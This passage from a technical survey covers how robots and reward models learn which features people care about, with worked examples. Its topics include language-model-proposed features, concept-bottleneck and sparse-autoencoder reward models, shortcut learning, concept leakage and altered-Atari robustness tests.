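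In simulation, this improved the reward of the robot's chosen paths by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, averaged over 20 combinations of scene and neglected features. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions.

The robot can also tell the user which feature it is unsure about and ask her to focus on it. In a study with 12 people, discarding the bad estimate and naming the feature each improved the learned reward after ten questions ($p < 0.001$ for both), and doing both improved it more. Participants also found the questions easier when the robot named the feature. The researchers had told the robot which feature was neglected, so the study did not test what happens when the robot names the wrong one.

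A drawback of naming a feature is that the robot interprets each answer as if no other feature existed. In simulations with one neglected feature, the learned reward improved at first, then got worse as answers accumulated. The robot kept increasing the weight of the named feature and learned nothing about how to balance it against the others. Some participants noticed this problem. One was unsure "how much to prioritize" the named feature, and another had liked doing the balancing themselves. The owner's answer, "because of the colour", has the same limitation, since the robot can't learn from it how close to the laptop she would let it go to fetch a red mug.

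### Features proposed by a language model

In most of these methods, a person has already listed the features. A language model could write the list instead, since it was trained on a great deal of text about things like mugs, laptops and spilled coffee. *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) tested this in VIMA, the robot-arm simulation from the study of altered scenes. Given an instruction such as "bring me something to drink water out of", GPT-4 gave a yes-or-no answer on whether the target could have each possible object type and colour. The system then turned the camera image into a black-and-white mask that showed only the matching objects, and the robot learned from masked demonstrations. A policy that sees only the mask can't respond to the target's colour.

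Eighteen people also wrote such lists, once from scratch and once by editing GPT-4's answers. Policies trained with any of the three kinds of list needed fewer demonstrations than policies trained on the full images. Editing GPT-4's answers took people significantly less time than writing from scratch ($p < 0.001$), and the edited lists produced policies about as good as the unedited ones.

GPT-4 made some strange mistakes. When it was asked for vowels with multiple colours, it included plain yellow and plain dark green. When it was asked for consonants with a warm colour, it accepted "dark red and green stripe" but not "red and green stripe". It judged each item separately, so nothing made its answers consistent. The researchers also mistakenly left the letter T out of their list of correct consonants, though GPT-4 had included it. Current models would make fewer such errors, but they still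 couldn't know whether this owner thinks of her glass object as a mug or a cup.

That sort of preference is the subject of Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*. Their system looks for two demonstrations of the same instruction that differ although, according to the language model's list, the scenes contain the same relevant features. For example, a person steering a robot to a bin might go straight over a shirt on the floor but around a drill. The system tells GPT-4 how the scenes differ and that the person behaved differently, and GPT-4 returns possible preferences with probabilities. If the probabilities $p_i$ are spread out, so that the entropy

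$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

is 1 or more, the robot asks the person to state the preference. Otherwise it uses the likeliest one. With natural logarithms, three equally likely explanations have an entropy of 1.10, so the robot would ask. Two explanations with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.33, so it wouldn't.

When the robot never asked, policies trained this way tended to do better than those trained on feature lists drawn from the instruction alone, but the difference was significant in only four of nine scenarios. Twelve people then stated preferences of their own, such as a favourite food. They found this much less frustrating than editing a list of features ($p < 0.001$), and the resulting policies did better than those based on GPT-4's guesses.

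To test those policies, Peng and colleagues treated the lists that the same people had edited by hand as the correct answers. They justify this partly by citing the paper on altered scenes, but in that paper's pilot study, none of five users could pick out the relevant concepts unaided. A policy that matched a participant's edited list may therefore not have matched what the participant wanted.

On a real robot, the system learned to avoid a laptop after seeing only the detour around the drill. It had inferred, based on what people typically want, that the person wanted to avoid electronics. But the demonstration would fit a wish to avoid hard or sharp objects equally well, and if that was what the person meant, the robot might later walk over a pair of scissors.

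### Checking proposals against demonstrations

Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, use a person's demonstrations to decide whether the list is complete. Their method, ALGAE, begins with a single feature, the distance to the goal, and repeats four steps:

1. It fits the weights of the current features to the demonstrations.
2. It finds the best path according to the resulting reward.
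3. If this path differs too much from a demonstration, it shows both to GPT-4o and asks for one missing feature that explains the difference.
4. GPT-4o writes code that calculates the feature, and the method adds it to the list.

If a robot that takes only the goal into account carries coffee straight over a laptop, but its owner carried the coffee around it, GPT-4o might propose "distance to the laptop" to explain the difference. The table shows results for a simulated arm after the researchers moved the relevant object. A score of 1 is the best possible path and 0 is the worst.

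| Missing feature | ALGAE | Reward learned from the raw state | GPT-4o lists all features at once | GPT-4o writes the whole reward | Random path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the laptop | 0.93 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| Height above the table | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| How upright the cup is | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| Distance to the person | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.38 |

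ALGAE clearly helped with the laptop. Its lead in the other rows is small or absent, and with three runs per result, the standard errors were as high as 0.15. When GPT-4o had to list every feature at once, it tended to include many irrelevant ones. When two features were missing, ALGAE's reward improved with each round.

The prompts made the arm's task easier than it would be in a kitchen. They listed only the laptop, the person and the table, and included an instruction for GPT-4o to consider how the robot's position and orientation might affect bringing coffee. The method's stopping rule also compared the paths on the true features, which wouldn't be available to a real robot. Peng and colleagues suggest that a person could instead decide when to stop by watching the robot.

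The demonstrations are a check on the language model, because a feature that doesn't explain the owner's behaviour fits them poorly. But they can't separate features that vary together. If the laptop never moved, only the language model's common sense would favour "distance to the laptop" over "distance from the left end of the table". Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only when that common sense matches what the user wants.

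### Who decides what is relevant

In ALGAE and the automatic version of *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*, the user never sees the list of features the language model proposes, so the proposals replace her judgement. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* lets her decide only when the model's confidence is low, but a model can be confident in a wrong answer. An owner who likes her mug near the laptop has an unusual preference about an ordinary task, which is where a model would be most confident in the usual answer and she would be least likely to be consulted.

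If the user edits the model's list, the model's proposals serve only as prompts. They may well help, since people recognise objectives that they fail to list. But the studies of GPT-4's lists haven't shown that the user's edits improve the robot's performance. The edited and unedited lists did about equally well on tasks such as fetching a heart or a vowel, where everyone agrees on the answer and a user has little to add. The case for asking her is stronger for "get my mug", because a model can suggest that mugs may be glass, but only she can say whether this one counts.

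In a third arrangement, the user speaks first and the model translates her words into features. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* supports this arrangement, arguing that a correction in words can directly state which features the robot should represent. This leaves the decision with the user, but she first has to notice that something is missing.

### Reward models for chatbots

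Developers of language models collect comparisons on a much larger scale. They show a rater two answers to the same prompt, train a reward model to predict which one the rater prefers, and then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is usually a single network whose scores don't indicate why one answer beat another.

Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, put a layer of named concepts into the reward model, much like the layer in a bottleneck policy. There are ten: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, safety and readability. The reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is

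$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{10} w_k(x)\,c_k(x,y),$$

where $c_k$ is how strongly the answer shows concept $k$ and $w_k$ is how much that concept matters for this prompt. A developer who suspects that long answers win because of their length could look at the weight on verbosity.

The concepts need labels, such as which of two answers is more readable. UltraFeedback, the dataset that Laguna and colleagues used, has 63,967 prompts with four answers each. Labelling just one pair of answers per prompt for all ten concepts would take about 640,000 judgements. Their method therefore buys labels in batches of 320, choosing the pairs and concepts with the highest expected information gain. For a possible label $s$, this is

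$$H\big(\mathbb{E}_{\theta}[\,p(s \mid \theta)\,]\big) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H\big(p(s \mid \theta)\big)\big],$$

where $\theta$ ranges over the versions of the model that are still plausible. Suppose half of these versions give a 90% chance that the first answer is more readable, and the other half give 10%. The average is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit, but each version alone has an entropy of only 0.47 bits. The gain is 0.53 bits, because the label would show which versions are right. If every version gives 50%, the answers may simply be equally readable, and the gain is zero.

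Choosing labels this way improved the accuracy of the concepts faster than choosing at random. Laguna and colleagues show this difference as a learning curve and don't report how many fewer labels the method needs. Picking the labels with the greatest variance did not help noticeably, which fits the example, since variance is also high when two answers are hard to tell apart. The better labels made the model's explanations more accurate, but its predictions of which answer the rater prefers were about equally accurate under every method.

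GPT-4o, rather than people, judged the ten concepts. The researchers then calculated each overall preference as a weighted sum of those judgements, so the concepts explain the preferences by construction. Real raters might also care about humour, or about whether an answer flatters them, but this experiment could not have detected that. The gains also disappeared when the researchers used a newer language model to represent the text. They suspect that the model had already seen UltraFeedback in training.

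### Discovering what raters reward

Other researchers start from the preference data and look for the features that drive it. They use sparse autoencoders, the tool Gorton and Lewis used to break an image classifier's activity into a small number of active features. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) applies one to a reward model, so that each feature has a weight in the final score and a written description. One feature with a positive weight responds to mathematical reasoning. Another is described as "guidance and support", though the sample texts that activate it include "Take care!" and an offer to help with something else. A developer who read only the description might approve of this feature, but the samples suggest that the model partly rewards polite endings.

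A readable list of features may also be incomplete. *SparseRM* (2025) selects the features most relevant to preferences and reports that using more than 128 of them helped little or made predictions worse, possibly because the extra ones were noise. But predictions based only on how active the selected features were had limited accuracy, so the method also uses information about the directions in which the network stores them.

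*The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) studies the next stage, in which the preferences are used to train the language model itself. Its method strengthens or weakens sparse features to meet those preferences, so a person can examine what the training changed. Its preference data also come from UltraFeedback, which uses AI feedback in place of human ratings. The training may therefore strengthen features that matter a lot to the AI judge but very little to the people who will read the answers.

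## Testing whether a correction has changed what the agent relies on

An agent's score after a correction is weak evidence of whether the correction changed what the agent relies on. Agents are scored in situations where their shortcuts mostly work, so they can do well with or without them. Delfosse and colleagues trained Pong agents that could not see the opponent. These agents scored about the same in the standard game as agents that could see it, although they had learned a different way to play. A score can also rise after a failed correction, because most corrections add training data and the agent may benefit from the extra practice.

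In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) trained an image classifier to tell cats from dogs in pictures with four added marks, such as a border or a coloured corner. Each mark matched the right answer 95% of the time. The classifier was right on 99.2% of new pictures of the same kind, but on 0% of pictures with the worst combination of misleading marks. It could have been right about 73% of the time by using only the animals.

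### Before and after

The direct test is to alter one concept, hold the rest fixed and count how often the agent's action changes. The test uses the same scenes and alterations before and after the correction. If changing the mug's material to glass changed the robot's action in 60 of 100 kitchen scenes before the correction and in 5 afterwards, its reliance on material has fallen from 0.6 to 0.05.

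The test should also include relevant concepts, because a robot that has stopped moving would show no reliance on material but would also ignore where the mug stands. It also needs enough scenes. A policy that still reacts to glass in 3% of scenes would show no change in any of 100 scenes about 5% of the time, since $0.97^{100} \approx 0.05$.

Editing an image can disturb a policy even if the edited concept doesn't matter, so the test needs a placebo edit for comparison. Alavi first compared the edits under test with minor pixel changes. This method wrongly flagged 10 of 30 placebo edits, such as replacing a background with another of the same type, as shortcuts. There were no false alarms when the comparison edits used the same operation as the edit under test. For the mug, a suitable placebo would use the same image editor to replace one ceramic surface with another.

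### Three clues to the same mug

Testing only the concept that the user corrected can miss other changes in what the agent relies on. Suppose a robot has three clues to which of two objects is its owner's mug. In training, its camera correctly identifies which object has a handle 80% of the time, and the mug is the blue object 95% of the time and the object on the coaster 90% of the time. The clues are correlated because each usually indicates the mug, but their errors are independent.

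The most accurate policy gives each clue a weight of $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$, where $q$ is the probability that the clue is right. The weights are 1.39 for the handle, 2.94 for colour and 2.20 for the coaster. Any two outweigh the third, so the robot follows the majority of the clues.

The owner now says that colour shouldn't matter, and the robot retrains on scenes where colour varies randomly. The weight on colour falls to zero and the other weights stay the same, but the coaster now always outweighs the handle.

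| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Action changes when colour points to the other object | 26% | 0% |
| Action changes when the coaster is under the other object | 23% | 100% |
| Action changes when the handle is on the other object | 14% | 0% |
| Correct choices in ordinary scenes | 96.7% | 90% |
| Correct choices when the coaster misleads | 76% | 0% |

The robot now takes whatever is on the coaster, even though the first row shows a complete success. The owner never mentioned the coaster, and the robot ignores the handle, the only clue she would want it to use. If she also ruled out the coaster as a clue, the robot would use the handle and be right 80% of the time, wherever the coaster was.

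### One shortcut in place of another

Alavi analyses this effect in a model of the same kind. Let $s_c$ be the weight of the relevant feature and $s_j$ the weight of shortcut $j$. When the relevant feature is right, the classifier's margin is

$$M = s_c + \sum_{\text{helpful}} s_j - \sum_{\text{misleading}} s_j,$$

and it answers correctly if $M > 0$. Removing a helpful shortcut $j$ turns a correct answer into a wrong one exactly when $0 < M \le s_j$. In the mug example, a misleading coaster gives a margin of $1.39 + 2.94 - 2.20 = 2.13$, which is less than colour's 2.94. Colour had been protecting the robot from the coaster.

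Alavi also proves that removing a shortcut never lowers accuracy in the worst group of cases, though it can lower accuracy in others. A classifier of land and water bird photographs showed both effects. The background matched the type of bird 95% of the time, and a watermark matched it 90% of the time. Training the classifier to ignore the background raised accuracy in the worst group from 66.5% to 93.4%, but lowered it from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark did not match the bird. Training it to ignore the watermark instead raised worst-group accuracy to 85.8%, but lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% where only the background did not match. Ignoring both raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

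The damage was greater with more shortcuts. In a version of the cat and dog task with eight kinds of mark, training the classifier to ignore four of them cut accuracy by 42 percentage points on pictures where only the other four were misleading.

Shortcuts are also harder to detect when there are many of them, because changing one rarely alters the answer if the others outweigh it. In the mug example, all three clues agree in about 68% of scenes, and in those scenes changing any one clue doesn't change the robot's choice. With eight marks, a test that counted changed answers found no shortcuts in three of five training runs, but measuring how much each edit changed the network's internal score for its answer revealed all eight. A tester could likewise record the scores behind each of an agent's actions, or alter several concepts at once.

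These experiments used image classifiers and marks the researcher added, so they don't show how often robots swap one shortcut for another. A survey of language models, *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), lists how coexisting shortcuts affect one another as a question for future research.

### Concept layers that carry extra information

Removing a concept's unit from a concept bottleneck doesn't end the policy's reliance on that concept if other units carry the same information, a problem researchers call leakage. Leakage can happen because units often output a degree, such as 0.93, instead of yes or no, and the exact number can depend on things other than the named concept.

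*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) describes a network that has to tell odd digits from even ones using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". The images contain no 4s or 5s, so both concepts are always false and should be useless. The network can still predict the answer better from the exact numbers it predicts for the concepts than from yes-or-no values. According to *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), these numbers preserve some of the original image's structure.

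*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as the information that the exact values $\hat c$ add about the answer $y$ once the yes-or-no values $c$ are known:

$$I_{\text{leakage}} = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat c, c).$$

Suppose odd and even digits are equally common, and the unit for "is a 4" outputs 0.01 for every even digit and 0.03 for every odd one. Both values round to "no", so the rounded output leaves one bit of uncertainty about whether the digit is odd or even. The exact output removes that uncertainty, so the unit leaks one bit.

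*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes inter-concept leakage, where a unit carries information about a concept other than its own, from task leakage, where a unit carries information about the answer that its own concept doesn't explain. Inter-concept leakage could undo the removal of "material" from a mug-fetching robot if the unit for the mug's position also varied with the mug's surface. Almudévar and colleagues describe how rounding every unit to yes or no limits this leakage, but according to the 2021 work, leakage may be a problem whatever form the concepts take.

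A tester has to alter the scene itself, because changing a deleted "material" value in the layer can have no effect, so that test would always pass. The tester could instead replace the mug with a glass one and watch the arm. If the arm behaves differently, information about the material is still reaching it through another unit.

Misreading concepts can also leave a policy unable to distinguish between states that need different actions. Raman and colleagues treat these errors as independent. Under that assumption, if a yes-or-no concept differs between two states and the vision system reads it correctly 90% of the time, the two readings differ only $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$ of the time.

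### Explanations that look right

A user might instead check a correction by looking at an explanation of the agent's behaviour. This works only if the explanation is faithful, meaning it reflects what the policy computes. The importance maps for Pong looked sensible even though the agent was following the opponent, so a map could look equally sensible before and after a correction.

The direct test can also check an explanation. If an explanation attributes an action to the ball's position, moving the ball should change the action, and moving something the explanation leaves out should not. A decision tree passes this test automatically if it chooses the actions itself. If it only imitates a neural network that still chooses them, the two may disagree in the unfamiliar scenes where the user needs an explanation. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*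 (2025) relates agents' patterns of attention to how well they cope with altered versions of Breakout, which is a step towards checking attention maps against behaviour.

### Atari games made easier

The largest tests of what trained agents rely on use altered video games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* introduced HackAtari, a collection of more than 224 variations on 33 Atari games, made by changing values in memory while the games run. Most variations make the game easier or change only its appearance. If a game becomes harder, a lower score may just reflect the added difficulty, but a lower score in an easier game suggests that the agent relied on something the change removed.

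The researchers tested agents on 17 of the games without retraining them. The table shows typical scores for agents trained with three common algorithms, before and after some of the changes.

| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: all the cars stand still | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Pong: the opponent stops moving after returning the ball | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
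| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Boxing: the player's character is red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |

In Freeway, the player only has to walk a chicken across a road, but most agents could no longer do it once the traffic stopped. IMPALA held up best in several games, but it still lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games that the researchers also tested on people. Some scores rose, such as DQN's in the shooting game StarGunner, which went from about 59,000 to 235,000 when the flying enemies stood still.

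Agents that receive a list or mask of objects coped better with changes in appearance. One scored 96 in Boxing with either colour, but 0 in Freeway with the cars stopped. The concept-based agents with decision trees had the smallest overall drop, about 20%.

For comparison, about 130 people recruited online each practised one of the 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and altered versions for 15 minutes each. Average scores were higher on the altered version in 13 games, and much higher in 11 of them. They were slightly lower in BankHeist, where the change added police cars, and more clearly lower in MsPacman, where it rearranged the maze.

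The human results support the claim that most of these changes made the games easier, but they are less useful for measuring the gap between people and agents. Everyone played the altered version last, so some of the improvement may come from practice. People could also adapt during those 15 minutes, while the agents could not learn.

A lower score is also only indirect evidence of reliance. In Kangaroo, the agents had learned to collect points by punching monkeys, so removing the monkeys mainly showed that they had learned the wrong goal. And once an altered scene changes one action, the rest of the game unfolds differently, so the final score combines the effects of both.

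Agents show similar weaknesses in newer tests. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds Atari games as editable code, which allows changes HackAtari could not make, such as moving the ladders in Kangaroo. Agents trained on 15 of these games performed worse under most changes, including changes that made the game simpler. The researchers warn that some changes alter the goal or the best strategy, which makes a drop in performance hard to interpret.

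The size of the performance drop depends heavily on the test. In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 13 Atari games and tested them on HackAtari variations of ten of those games. Two agents that received objects' positions on the screen lost 30% and 62% of their performance, but the same designs lost only 4% and 7% when they received positions relative to the player's character. An agent that saw the screen image lost 7%, far less than the table above would suggest, probably because the researchers used a different selection of games and changes. The HackAtari tests alone would have made this agent look robust, but it lost 88% when the researchers shifted the whole picture slightly without altering the game.

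These are small neural networks trained on one game at a time, but they are still competitive players. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that PPO agents ranked first in 14 of 16 Atari games when compared with vision-language models over 30-second stretches of play.

### Repeated rounds of correction

A user can correct shortcuts one at a time, testing the agent again after each correction to find the next. In Alavi's model, the edit that changes the network's score the most reveals the strongest shortcut first, and the user can stop once the relevant feature outweighs all the remaining shortcuts combined. If the mug had been on the coaster in only 75% of training scenes, the coaster's weight would have been 1.10, less than the handle's 1.39, so removing colour alone would have been enough.

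The procedure worked well when exact edits were available. In the cat and dog task with four marks, it found all four in every run, and worst-group accuracy rose from 0% to 71.3%, compared with 70.9% when the shortcuts were known in advance. Another version proposed possible shortcuts by comparing pictures the classifier got wrong with those it classified correctly with high confidence. In one run on the bird photographs, it detected the watermark only in the second round, after the classifier had learned to ignore the background.

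Repeated rounds of correction and testing are becoming faster for agents as well. JAXtari can train an agent from screen images for 100 million steps in under an hour on one graphics processor, so a researcher could correct and retest a game agent several times a day. Each round would take longer for a home robot that needs new demonstrations.

Each round also depends on someone correctly judging what doesn't matter. Suppose colour is gone, the coaster is right 75% of the time, and a fraction $\delta$ of the training copies wrongly swap which object has the handle. The handle appears to be right only $0.8 - 0.6\delta$ of the time, and at $\delta \approx 0.08$ it is no more reliable than the coaster. In the bird photographs, with only the background covered, a 5% rate of such wrong edits cut worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. Participants in Peng and colleagues' study of altered scenes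 sometimes made this kind of mistake, so user errors could seriously harm performance.

### Changes that nobody tests

The rounds can reveal a shortcut only if at least one edit changes it. When Alavi replaced the exact edits for the bird photographs with ones from an image generator, worst-group accuracy fell from 98.0% to 78.9%. Across three sets of pictures, only 14% to 43% of the generated edits that passed an automatic check had changed the background. A separate network that learned to generate its own edits painted over the object, and its automatic checker accepted most of the results.

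Alavi also derives an upper limit on the error rate of a corrected model, using a sample of edits that people have checked. The limit held in every test on the bird photographs, but it was loose, at about 8% to 9% when the measured error was below 2%. It covers only the kinds of edit tested, applied one at a time, so it doesn't account for shortcuts that none of those edits alter or for errors caused by two changes together.

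Public tests become less informative if developers train agents on them. The HackAtari researchers acknowledge that agents may overfit to their variations, but they believe that an agent trained only on the original game has probably learned the intended task if it can handle enough variations. A developer who corrects an agent with altered scenes should therefore reserve some kinds of change for testing. Even then, an unnamed texture of the sort that adversarial examples exploit may stay constant in every test scene, so the tests would not show whether the agent relies on it.

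A shortcut that never fails in the owner's kitchen does her no harm, and if one fails often, she will soon notice and can start another round of feedback. The difficult cases are shortcuts that rarely fail but do serious harm when they do. If a shortcut misleads the robot in one task out of 1,000 and the robot does ten tasks a day, the first failure will take about 100 days on average to appear. That is acceptable if the robot brings the wrong mug, but not if it presses too hard on a patient's arm.
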